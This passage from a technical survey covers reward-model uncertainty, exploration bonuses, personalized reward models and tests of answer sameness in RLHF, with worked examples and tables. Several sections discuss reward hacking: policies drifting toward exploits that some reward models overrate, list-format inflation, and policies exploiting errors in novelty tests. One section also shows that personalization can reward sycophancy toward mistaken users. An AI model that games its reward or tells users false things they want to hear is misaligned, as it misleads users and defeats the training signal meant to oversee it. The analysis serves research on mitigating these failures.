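Another pessimistic rule is to take the ensemble's lowest score. Coste and colleagues tested this rule and one that subtracts a multiple of the variance.

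Suppose three replies all have a mean score of 1.0. Two are of a familiar kind and have spreads of 0.1, while the third is unfamiliar and has a spread of 0.5. With k = 1, the pessimistic rewards are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the optimistic rewards are 1.1, 1.1 and 1.5. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.4 changes the optimal odds by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. If the reference policy makes all three replies equally likely, the optimal policies are:

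| Reward used | Each familiar reply | Unfamiliar reply | Effective number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 |
| Pessimistic | 49.5% | 0.9% | 2.1 |
| Optimistic | 1.8% | 96.5% | 1.2 |

The last column gives the Vendi score, assuming the three replies have nothing in common. Optimism narrows the choice more here because only one reply is unfamiliar. With one familiar reply and two unfamiliar ones, the pessimistic and optimistic figures would swap.

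However, unfamiliar replies are usually rare under the reference policy, which changes the result. If the reference policy gives the unfamiliar reply 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, optimism raises the unfamiliar reply to 36% and leaves the others at 32% each. Pessimism cuts it to 0.02%. An optimistic bonus can therefore counteract the KL penalty's pull toward the replies most likely under the reference policy, although the split is nearly even here only because of the chosen k and β.

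Using the minimum of five scores has a similar effect to a pessimistic k slightly above 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. That would make the unfamiliar reply about 105 times less likely than each of the others.

Five models also give a poor estimate of the spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate a relative error of about 71% in the variance, which corresponds to roughly 35% in the spread. If two replies each have a true spread of 0.1, their estimates would typically differ by about 0.05. With k = 1, this error alone makes one reply 1.6 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and about 150 times as likely at β = 0.01.

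### Unusual answers and exploits

Penalizing uncertainty is meant to limit reward hacking. Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judges and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. When they trained a policy on the ensemble's mean score, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy was moving toward responses that some members overrated. With a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

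With the pessimistic rewards, a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.01 was also enough to stop the larger model's scores from falling late in training, while a single reward model needed 0.2. This improves quality but could reduce variety, because a smaller β magnifies the effect of small reward gaps.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) drop the KL penalty in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They fine-tune the reward model to give lower scores to the responses it would select from a batch, while still fitting the human choices. On a summarization task, this raised the selected summaries' win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. They warn that too much pessimism underrates good policies and excludes them. Even well-judged pessimism doesn't protect variety in this setup, because without a KL penalty the objective favors only the top-scoring response.

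Pessimism also penalizes good answers for being unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction is far off, they treat the response as atypical and lower its score. Reinforcement learning more often uses this kind of error as a bonus for novelty. On grade-school mathematics problems, one of the reasoning tasks they tested, choosing the best of 512 answers by reward alone gave 71.5% accuracy, and adding the penalty raised this to 81.1%. Choosing the most typical answer without using the reward gave 80.3%.

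In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the expected format from 976th place out of 1,000 to first. Being typical suggests that an arithmetic answer is correct, but the same rule would favor the most conventional story opening. They themselves criticize an earlier method for blocking better responses that are only slightly unusual.

However, pessimism can preserve variety when the policy would otherwise collapse onto an exploit. Imagine twenty good jokes that all five reward models score at about 1.0, with a spread of 0.1, and a piece of gibberish that one model scores at 3 and the other four at 0.5. Training a policy at β = 0.1 against that one model alone would multiply the odds of the gibberish over any given joke by exp(20), or nearly 500 million. Across the ensemble, the gibberish has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 1.0. Subtracting the spread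 from the mean gives the gibberish a reward of 0 and each joke a reward of 0.9, so the policy keeps all twenty jokes and almost never produces the gibberish.

This protection depends on the models giving the exploit different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy on the average score of five separately pretrained reward models, and the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. All five models tended to score lists higher, so subtracting the spread of their scores from the average would probably have changed little. The policy answered many different questions in the same format, which is a loss of cross-input diversity.

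There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Neither of the 2023 ensemble papers counted how many different answers the trained policies gave to the same prompt.

### Exploration during training

Optimism is mainly a way to learn about responses that the reward model can't yet score reliably. It makes most sense in online training, where people label new responses as the policy changes and the reward model is trained on those labels. As labels accumulate, the spread and the bonus shrink, and how often the policy gives a reply depends more on the reply's estimated quality. The spread is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent comparisons, so 25 times as many would cut the unfamiliar reply's spread from 0.5 to 0.1. If its mean stayed at 1.0, the three replies would have equal optimistic rewards, and the optimal policy would give each a third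 of the time. If the labels lowered its mean to 0.7, the policy would give it only about 2% of the time.

If the reward model never receives new labels, its uncertainty doesn't shrink. The uncertainty bonus then keeps pushing the policy toward responses that the reward model can't score reliably, which makes reward hacking more likely.

The theoretical paper *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) recomputes its optimism bonus each round as new preferences arrive. For math problems, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* uses a count in place of a reward model's uncertainty. An answer that has appeared N times for a question earns a bonus proportional to √(1/N), a factor that falls from 1 at the first appearance to 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000.

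Exploration during training can help even when the final policy has no variety. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used an ensemble to help choose which responses to compare. With a large reward model simulating the human choices, the method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary training on 200,000. The paper measured win rates with the policy always picking the most likely next token. A policy used this way always gives the same answer to a given prompt, so its Distinct is 1 however widely it explored in training.

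*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats varied answers as the rational response to not knowing which reward function is right. The paper introduces the set-level design ROSA.

### Optimistic methods that measured diversity

Two studies of exploration bonuses did measure the diversity of the outputs, although neither took its bonus from a reward ensemble.

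Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common type of exploration bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged under the usual KL penalty. Their replacement encourages the policy to put less probability on rejected responses that the reference policy already produces. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate over the starting model rose from 73.1% without the new bonus to between 74.3% and 75.0% with its three versions. Diversity barely changed: the share of distinct bigrams was 27.0% without the bonus and between 26.9% and 27.4% with it. This measure pools responses to many prompts, so it could miss a change in the number of different answers to each prompt.

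The bonus helped more in a separate mathematics experiment that trained only on problems the reference policy had failed to solve in two attempts. Average pass@16 across three standard test sets was 56.9% without the bonus and up to 62.8% with it.

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported larger gains in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As the policy generates text, a small network predicts how each new token will change the reference model's internal state. The prediction error becomes a bonus unless the token was the policy's most likely choice. Errors shrink as the text becomes familiar, but the method rescales the bonuses within each response, which works against their decline.

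The table gives results for ten responses per prompt. Wording diversity is the share of distinct n-grams. A lower similarity score means the responses differ more in meaning. Each diversity cell gives the model's scores after supervised fine-tuning, after ordinary RLHF, and after RLHF with the bonus.

| Task and model | Wording diversity | Similarity in meaning | Reward score, without → with bonus |
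|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Gemma-2B | 0.186 → 0.169 → 0.190 | 0.677 → 0.767 → 0.731 | −1.01 → −0.90 |
| Summaries, Gemma-2B | 0.404 → 0.213 → 0.284 | 0.538 → 0.702 → 0.672 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Summaries, Gemma-7B | 0.358 → 0.118 → 0.136 | 0.544 → 0.760 → 0.748 | 2.02 → 2.02 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 → 0.172 → 0.242 | 0.550 → 0.697 → 0.685 | 1.14 → 1.17 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 → 0.228 → 0.292 | 0.565 → 0.666 → 0.655 | 3.33 → 3.49 |

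On summaries, the bonus recovered between 8% and 51% of the wording diversity that RLHF had removed, but only 6% to 18% of the diversity in meaning. For Gemma-2B on chat, it recovered about 40% of the lost diversity in meaning. Reward scores mostly held steady or rose, and the largest drop Sun, Chai and colleagues mention for chat is 0.03. However, these scores come from the reward model used to train the policy, so they are weak evidence that quality was preserved.

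Other designs measure unfamiliarity against the model's own recent samples. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes a bonus from the model's hidden states, using much the same mathematics as RewardUQ's Bayesian layer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a version of this bonus, with a weight of 0.1, to a quality reward for tasks without checkable answers. If three of four responses have the same vector and the fourth's vector points in an unrelated direction, the fourth earns about three times the bonus of each of the others, even if it is a poor response.

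To keep such a bonus from rewarding bad text, *CDE* (2025) caps it at a fraction of the original reward. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with questions that have a final answer, combines optimism about rare answers with caution about uncertain ones:

bonus = (1 − share of samples giving the answer) × (1 − uncertainty)

An answer that appears in one of ten samples earns 0.72 if its uncertainty is 0.2, but only 0.09 if its uncertainty is 0.9.

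## Reward models conditioned on the user or split into several heads

A user-conditioned reward model takes information about the user as an extra input, so the same answer can score well for one person and badly for another. A predicted range of scores can show that people disagree about an answer, but not which of them is asking. A multi-head model scores several qualities of an answer separately and then combines the scores.

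Suppose 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, and everyone picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the brief answer wins 58% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary reward training fits exactly this kind of average, weighted by group size. The resulting reward gap is log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, much smaller than each user's own gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in favor of the kind they prefer. Even so, at β = 0.1 with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy for the pooled reward gives the brief answer 96% of the time.

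Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far each group's results fall short of those from a policy trained for that group alone. This bound grows as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its tastes become more distinctive. In a test with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were equal in size. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing.

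### Inferring taste from a few choices

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents variational preference learning (VPL), which estimates a user's taste from a handful of earlier choices. An encoder network turns each pair of chosen and rejected outputs into a vector, then combines the vectors into a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that represents the user's taste. The reward model takes z as an input, so r(y) becomes r(y, z). Training maximizes the probability of the user's other choices while penalizing distributions of z that differ from a standard bell curve. The method needs several choices from the same person, but nobody has to define types of user in advance.

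The inference works much like updating odds. In the example, the system gives a user a 40% chance of wanting detail before seeing any choices. That chance rises to 86% after the user picks a detailed answer over a brief one, and to 98% after a second such pick.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users, some of whom always preferred the more helpful response and others the more honest one. They left out pairs on which all users agreed, so a pooled model had little to learn. With GPT-2, a small early language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices and the pooled model 49.8%. VPL still did better than the pooled model when a quarter of the answers it used to infer z were wrong. When half were wrong, the answers carried no information and VPL did no better than the pooled model. The policy can also take z as an input, but Poddar and colleagues trained such policies only on simulated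 control tasks, such as navigating a maze.

VPL can stop using z altogether. Kim and Kim (2026) showed this in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they trained VPL on data with four simulated types of user. In every setting they tried, the encoder produced the same distribution of z for everyone. This is called posterior collapse. It is different from mode collapse but has a related effect here, because the reward model becomes a pooled one again. The collapse can happen because the reward model can predict many choices from the text alone, and ignoring z makes the penalty disappear.

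Kim and Kim's remedy, SPL, creates an imaginary opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices. Training pushes the average z of the user and that of the opposite to have opposite signs, which is impossible if z is the same for everyone. SPL also adjusts how strongly z affects the reward, so that a clear taste counts for more than an uncertain one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four types of user, accuracy was 62.2% with SPL, compared with 57.1% with VPL. With two types, the gain was smaller, from 62.7% to 63.7%.

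### Mixtures of typical users

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each user as a blend of a few prototype users. Responses and tastes share a learned space, and a response scores higher the closer it lies to the user's ideal point:

ideal point = w₁ × prototype 1 + … + w_K × prototype K

The weights w are at least zero and add up to one. The model learns the space, the prototypes and each user's weights from choices. For a new user, it only has to learn the weights.

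In a simplified example, brief, medium and detailed answers sit at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a length scale, with one prototype at each end. A user weighted 25% toward the brief prototype and 75% toward the detailed one has an ideal point at 0.75. If the score is minus the squared distance from that point, the medium and detailed answers tie at −0.06, while the brief one scores −0.56. The tie preserves the reference policy's odds between those two, so this user could get either. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, so it can represent someone who wants brief weather reports and detailed recipes.

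PAL does well when tastes clearly differ. In an experiment on images, Chen, Rege and colleagues used color filters to create two groups with opposed tastes. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for a model with one shared taste. But on real people's choices between summaries, PAL predicted 59.7% correctly with five prototypes and 59.3% with one. The researchers suggest that strict labeling instructions had already removed much of the disagreement. Their simulations also suggest that several prototypes can predict worse than one when the model has too few choices from each user.

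### Accuracy with real users

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international preference study. They kept prompts that seemed open to personal taste and pairs of responses on which automated judges disagreed.

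SynthesizeMe describes the user in words. A language model generates possible explanations for some of the user's choices, and the method keeps those that best help predict the same user's other choices. The language model then writes a short persona, which the reward model receives along with a few informative examples of the user's choices.

The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

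| Test | Pooled | VPL | PAL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two types, GPT-2 (Poddar and colleagues) | 49.8% | 74.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulated, two types, Llama 8B (Kim and Kim) | 62.6% | 62.7% | not tested | SPL: 63.7% |
| Simulated, four types, Llama 8B (Kim and Kim) | 57.4% | 57.1% | not tested | SPL: 62.2% |
| Real, Chatbot Arena, Llama 8B (Ryan and colleagues) | 68.3% | 54.9% | 56.7% | SynthesizeMe: 69.7% |
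| Real, PRISM, Llama 8B (Ryan and colleagues) | 64.3% | 58.2% | 54.2% | SynthesizeMe: 62.7% |

With real users, the pooled model beat VPL and PAL by at least six points, though it had the advantage of training on the full, unfiltered datasets. Adding personas and examples to the pooled model made no clear difference, with both changes within the margin of error. Scarce data is probably part of the reason, since the median Chatbot Arena user supplied only seven comparisons. When Ryan and colleagues instead used a 70-billion-parameter model as a judge, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison from the user.

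### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al.) learns a separate reward model for each group of users but trains one policy for everyone. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the model that gives that user's choices the highest probability. It then retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that average.

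This rule can produce either varied answers or a uniform compromise. If a brief answer is worth 1 to users who prefer brevity and 0 to the others, and a detailed answer is worth the reverse, the best policy under the rule gives each answer half the time (ignoring the KL penalty). Both groups then average 0.5, and any other mix lowers one group's average, regardless of the 60/40 split between the groups. A single user who asks repeatedly gets both kinds of answer. But if a medium answer is worth 0.6 to everyone, the best policy gives only that answer.

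The result also depends on how the groups' scores compare, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine. Adding 0.5 to every score from the detail group doesn't change that group's preferences, but it moves the best mix of brief and detailed answers from 50/50 to 75/25. Poddar and colleagues faced a similar problem when training one policy for many users. They replaced each raw score with the response's average chance of beating other responses, which always lies between 0 and 1.

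Chakraborty and colleagues trained policies for three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows win rates over the starting model, as judged by GPT-4. The larger group comes first in the columns for unequal groups.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, 2 to 1 | Pooled, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
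| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 55.6% / 48.9% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with pooled training on unequal groups, including a 6-to-1 mix, the majority did at most about one point worse under MaxMin, and the minority did 4 to 16 points better. However, according to the setup, MaxMin learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with pooled training on equal groups. In that comparison, every group still did better under MaxMin, but by 0.8 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, too few to measure differences of a point or two.

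### Separate heads and a gate

A reward model can also give separate scores to the qualities that people disagree about. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, which predicts 19 scores for each response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network uses the prompt to produce 19 weights that add up to one, and the final reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The network can put more weight on safety for a prompt that might lead to unsafe answers, and more on helpfulness for a math problem. Because most of the scores tended to be higher for long answers, ArmoRM also subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each one.

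On RewardBench, which measures how well reward models agree with a set of preferred answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose main network it reuses. Its score was nearly as high as the 89.3 of a model about 40 times its size. But the gate's weights depend on the prompt and not on the user, so two people who send the same prompt get the same ranking of answers.

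Suppose a brief answer scores 0.9 for conciseness and 0.3 for detail, and a detailed answer scores the reverse. If the gate gives conciseness a weight of 0.6 and detail 0.4, the brief answer's final score is 0.66 and the detailed answer's is 0.54. Relative to the reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the brief answer over the detailed one by 3.3 at β = 0.1 and by about 160,000 at β = 0.01. With equal weights, the answers tie and keep their reference odds. Once the heads are combined into one score, the policy depends on the gap in that score, regardless of the number of heads.

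Newer designs also combine their scores into a single reward. Wang, He and colleagues, whose Diffusion Reward Model trains on ArmoRM's data, criticize gates for collapsing the scores, but they average their own model's scores into one reward for reinforcement learning. *PrefMoE* (2026), which scores sequences of states and actions rather than text, uses several expert heads to handle annotators with conflicting criteria, then blends them into one reward with a gate. The separate scores can still be used in other ways. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, can analyze ArmoRM's 19 scores individually, and a developer could replace the prompt-based gate with weights for each user.

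### Variety across users and variety for each user

The entropy of a policy's answers separates the variety that conditioning adds from the variety that one person sees. Let Y be the answer to a fixed prompt and U the type of user. Entropy H(Y) is the average of −log p(y), and it is zero when the answer is always the same. Since

−log p(y) = −log p(y|u) + log(p(y|u)/p(y)),

averaging over users and answers gives

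H(Y) = H(Y|U) + I(Y;U)

The left side is the variety across all users. H(Y|U) is the average variety within a type of user, and I(Y;U), the mutual information, is how much an answer reveals about the type of user who received it. Here is the brevity example in bits (logarithms to base 2), at β = 0.1 for the pooled and conditioned policies:

| Policy | Total variety | Within a type | Information about type | Answers of the preferred length |
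|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 | 59% |
| Random 60/40 mix for everyone | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 52% |
| Conditioned on type | 0.97 | about 0 | 0.97 | about 100% |
| Conditioned, with two equally likely versions of the preferred length | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 100% |

The random mix and the conditioned policy produce equally varied answers overall, but only the random mix gives the same person both kinds of answer. Nearly half of the random mix's answers are the wrong length.

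Conditioning on the user can narrow what each person sees. At β = 1, the pooled policy gives brief answers 58% of the time, while the conditioned policy gives each user the kind they prefer 90% of the time. This is because people of one type agree with each other more than the whole population does, which makes the reward gaps within a type larger. Conditioning alone is not enough for the case in the last row of the table, since small reward gaps and uneven reference odds still narrow the choice within a type.

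Conditioning on K user types can also multiply the effective number of answers by at most K. An answer can't contain more information about the user's type than the type's entropy, so I(Y;U) is at most H(U), which is at most log₂ K bits. If z collapses to the same value for everyone, as it did for VPL in Kim and Kim's four-type test, conditioning adds no variety.

The language-model experiments above measured accuracy, win rates, sentiment and length, but did not report Distinct or a similar count of different answers. Such a count would depend on how the test assigns user profiles. Drawing ten samples with one fixed profile measures variety within a user type, while choosing a new random profile for each sample measures total variety. The same policy could have a Distinct of 1 with a fixed profile and 2 with random profiles.

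The same person often accepts more than one answer to a prompt. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants in Malaysia to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts on locally relevant topics, with three people judging each prompt. Participants could accept any number of responses, and accepted about two of the three on average. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia formed. The study is small, and accepting two answers is different from wanting both. Still, it suggests that a policy with one answer per user type would leave out many answers those users would accept.

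### When the user is unknown

A new user has made no choices, so PAL can default to the average of the weights it has learned for other users. In the simplified version with 60% brevity users and 40% detail users, this puts the ideal point at 0.4. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the medium answer 80% of the time, the brief one 18% and the detailed one 2%, although the medium answer would not rank first under either prototype.

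VPL's policy trains on random values of z, so it can instead draw a new z for each answer to an unknown user. If the draws match the population, about 60% of answers will be brief and 40% detailed. This keeps both kinds available, although any single answer may be the wrong length. Showing one answer per profile would avoid that problem. Similarly, MoDA, another diversity method, has a policy answer in numbered roles, whereas ROSA uses several reward functions to score a set of answers.

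The system can also learn about a user by asking questions. Poddar and colleagues choose the comparisons that should reveal the most about z. In simulated control tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. For length, a chatbot could ask whether the user wants a short answer.

### Stereotypes and flattery

A profile based on little evidence can turn into a stereotype. After choosing a detailed response once, the user in the earlier example has an 86% chance of wanting detail. A policy that acts on the more likely type would give the other 14% of such users the wrong length every time they ask. The harm is greater when the profile affects opinions or advice as well as length.

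Demographic information is a weak substitute for a user's own choices. On PRISM, Ryan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge predicted 54.4% of choices with no information about the user, 53.9% with demographic details and 57.8% with examples of the user's choices. Demographics helped the smallest model by about three points. Written personas can be generic. The largest model's personas matched their own users' stated wishes 56% of the time and a randomly chosen user's wishes about 46% of the time.

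Conditioning can also reward sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, because some users prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose half of users hold a mistaken belief, and everyone values accuracy at 0.3 points and agreement with their own view at 1 point. In pooled data, the preferences for agreement mostly cancel out, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy favors the accurate answer by about 11 to 1. A policy conditioned on the mistaken users favors the false answer by about 1,100 to 1. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization could worsen sycophancy, but they did not measure it.

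Separate heads offer a partial safeguard. A developer could let the user's profile change the weights on length and tone but keep the weight on accuracy fixed, and include no head that rewards agreement. Users can also read and correct a written persona, which they can't easily do with the numbers in z.

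## Deciding when two answers count as the same

Conditioning on the user makes answers vary between people but adds little variety for any one person. To get different answers for the same person, training can give extra reward to a response that differs from the other samples for the same prompt. This requires a test of whether two responses are the same, and the policy can learn to exploit the test's errors.

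Four kinds of pairs are hard to judge:

- Two programming jokes both play on the two meanings of "bug".
- Two replies recommend the same wallet shop, one for its slim designs and the other for its warranty.
- Two stories have the same plot but different character names.
- Two proofs use the same method but arrange the algebra differently.

NoveltyBench treats two answers as different if the second would still benefit the user. By that standard, the jokes and the stories are repeats. Whether the shop replies are repeats depends on the reader, since the second one helps someone who is considering that shop but not someone who only wants a name. The proofs are also hard to classify. When Li and colleagues had a language model label pairs of math solutions, they told it to look for different strategies, but also to count solutions with the same general approach as different if a crucial step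 differed.

The table shows what each kind of test should decide, going by its definition.

| Test | Same pun | Same shop, new reasons | Same story, new names | Same proof method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared n-grams | Different if reworded | Mostly different | Partly different | Different if reworded |
| Embedding distance | Close | Close | Close | Close |
| Two-way entailment | Different | Different | Different | Unreliable |
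| Classifier trained on human labels | Same | Uncertain | Same | Needs separate training |
| Language model as judge | Depends on its instructions | Depends on its instructions | Depends on its instructions | Depends on its instructions |

### Wording and embeddings

Comparing n-grams takes the least compute of any test, because it only requires matching strings. In Li and colleagues' version, a response earns credit for the share of its 4-grams that appear in none of the other samples. A joke retold in entirely new words gets full credit. If a story mentions a name once every ten words, four of every ten 4-grams contain that name, so a copy with new names earns 40% of the credit. The test also fails to match short answers that mean the same thing but share no words, such as "Poland" and "The early Polish state", an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025).

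Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE, two scores based on shared n-grams, matched human judgments less well than a trained classifier did. N-gram scores also level off too early. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which measured the diversity of 5,809 sets of ten responses, the n-gram score was near its maximum for sets that a language-model judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity, while embedding distance kept rising up to the top rating.

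Measuring embedding distance takes one pass through a small network per response. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the paper that introduces MoDA, rewards each response for its distance from the nearest other response in its group. Which responses count as different depends on the network. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the average distance was almost identical for people (0.825) and models (0.824). It was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models when the embedding measured style. General-purpose embeddings agree with each other much better, and the three that *One Model, Many Modes* compared had correlations of 0.85 or more.

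A typical error is mistaking shared words for shared meaning. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), a language-model judge gave "Pythia" a score of 5 as a match for "Oracle of Delphi", but gave "Halo" only 1 as a match for "Halo Effect in Marketing". The embedding scores for the same pairs were 2.73 and 3.54. In training, this error would deny credit to a new idea expressed in familiar words.

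The average distance between answers barely rises once a sample contains a few unlike kinds of answer, and this weakness also affects training. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) rewarded average distance when training a model to recommend cities, and two major cities came to dominate its answers. Their method instead uses a determinant of the embeddings.

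### Two-way entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, treat two answers as the same if each entails the other. A small classifier takes both answers and the question as input, because "Paris" is not a claim on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Checking every pair in a group of eight answers in both directions takes 56 classifier passes, which is few enough that *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses the test inside a reinforcement learning reward.

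On short factual answers, the entailment test agrees well with people. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 generated answers by hand and found the test 92.7% and 95.5% accurate on two question sets. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several tests with one person's groupings of short answers. For questions whose answers fell into more than one group, entailment matched the person's grouping on 85% of pairs, a language model on 84%, and embeddings with the best distance threshold on 82%.

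The questions whose answers all meant the same thing are more informative for a novelty reward, because every pair judged different would earn undeserved credit. The entailment test made this mistake on 11% of pairs, the language model on 20%, and embeddings with a fixed threshold on 20% to 24%.

Requiring entailment in both directions is too strict for longer answers, since a detail that appears in only one answer breaks it in one direction. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) therefore accepts entailment in either direction. This makes "Bellroy" the same as "Bellroy, for its slim designs", but two replies with different reasons still count as different. Entailment is a poor standard for jokes and stories, because one joke doesn't follow logically from another, even if both use the same pun. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*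 (2026) leaves code out of its entailment measure because entailment has no useful meaning for programs.

### Learning the test from human labels

Zhang and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs of responses themselves, trained a small network called DeBERTa on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. Its accuracy is 79% in the main text but 71% in the appendix, while the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, is 0.811 in both. With 100 test pairs, either accuracy figure has a margin of error of at least eight points. These numbers are lower than those for entailment, but the task is harder because open-ended chat answers are longer and less clear-cut than the name of a capital city.

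The original classifier reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but Li and colleagues' training responses could each be up to 1,024 tokens long. So they used the same human labels to train a different network, ModernBERT, which can read 8,192 tokens. It agreed with the human labels on 78 of 100 held-out pairs. GPT-4o and o1-mini, asked the same question, agreed with them less often.

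A group of eight responses contains 28 pairs, so if the classifier's 78% accuracy also held for the policy's own responses, it would misjudge about six pairs per group. The labels come from chat and creative prompts, so the classifier can't simply be applied to mathematics. For math, Li and colleagues trained another classifier on labels from Llama-3.3-70B. Its 89% accuracy measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

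### A language model as judge

A language model can judge whether two answers are the same using whatever definition its instructions give. A developer could tell it to ignore character names when comparing stories, or to compare only the shop each answer names and not the reasons given. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses this flexibility to define similarity separately for each task.

The main drawback during training is the amount of computation. Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter run used 32 prompts per update with eight responses each, which gives 896 pairs to compare. Ten passes through 10,000 prompts would require 2.8 million comparisons. Li and colleagues decided that a large language model would need too much computation for this and used the small classifier. Showing the judge all the answers to a prompt at once takes less computation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*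 (2026) does this by prompting for a list of group numbers, one per answer, which would reduce the 896 comparisons to 32 longer requests.

Judges also disagree with each other about open-ended text. *One Model, Many Modes* had five language models rate the diversity of 95 sets of ten responses from 1 to 5. All five gave the same rating to only 5% of the sets. Their agreement score was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed more on the novelty of single responses, scoring 0.65. One judge rated diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than each of the others, so a fixed cutoff that works with one judge may fail with another.

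### From pairs to groups

A semantic partition sorts responses into groups that say the same thing. This is straightforward if sameness is transitive, meaning that whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Pairwise judgments often lack this property. Take three replies:

- A: "Bellroy, for its slim designs."
- B: "Bellroy."
- C: "Bellroy, for its warranty."

If entailment in either direction counts as a match, answers A and C can both match B without matching each other. A trained classifier can produce the same pattern, because a small change in wording can move a pair's score from just above the cutoff to just below it.

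Forming groups therefore requires a rule. *Intent Factored Generation* puts two responses in the same group if a chain of matching pairs connects them. NoveltyBench takes the responses in order and compares each new one with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The response joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. In the order A, B, C, the first two form a group, and C joins it if compared with B but starts a new group if compared with A. Distinct, the number of groups, can be 1 or 2 for the same three responses.

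The choice also changes the reward. Suppose each reply earns credit equal to the share of the other replies that count as different from it, the quantity that DARLING, Li and colleagues' method, combines with quality:

| Rule | Groups | Credit for A | Credit for B | Credit for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of links | A, B and C together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First match, comparing C with A | A and B together, C alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
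| Pairwise judgments without groups | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

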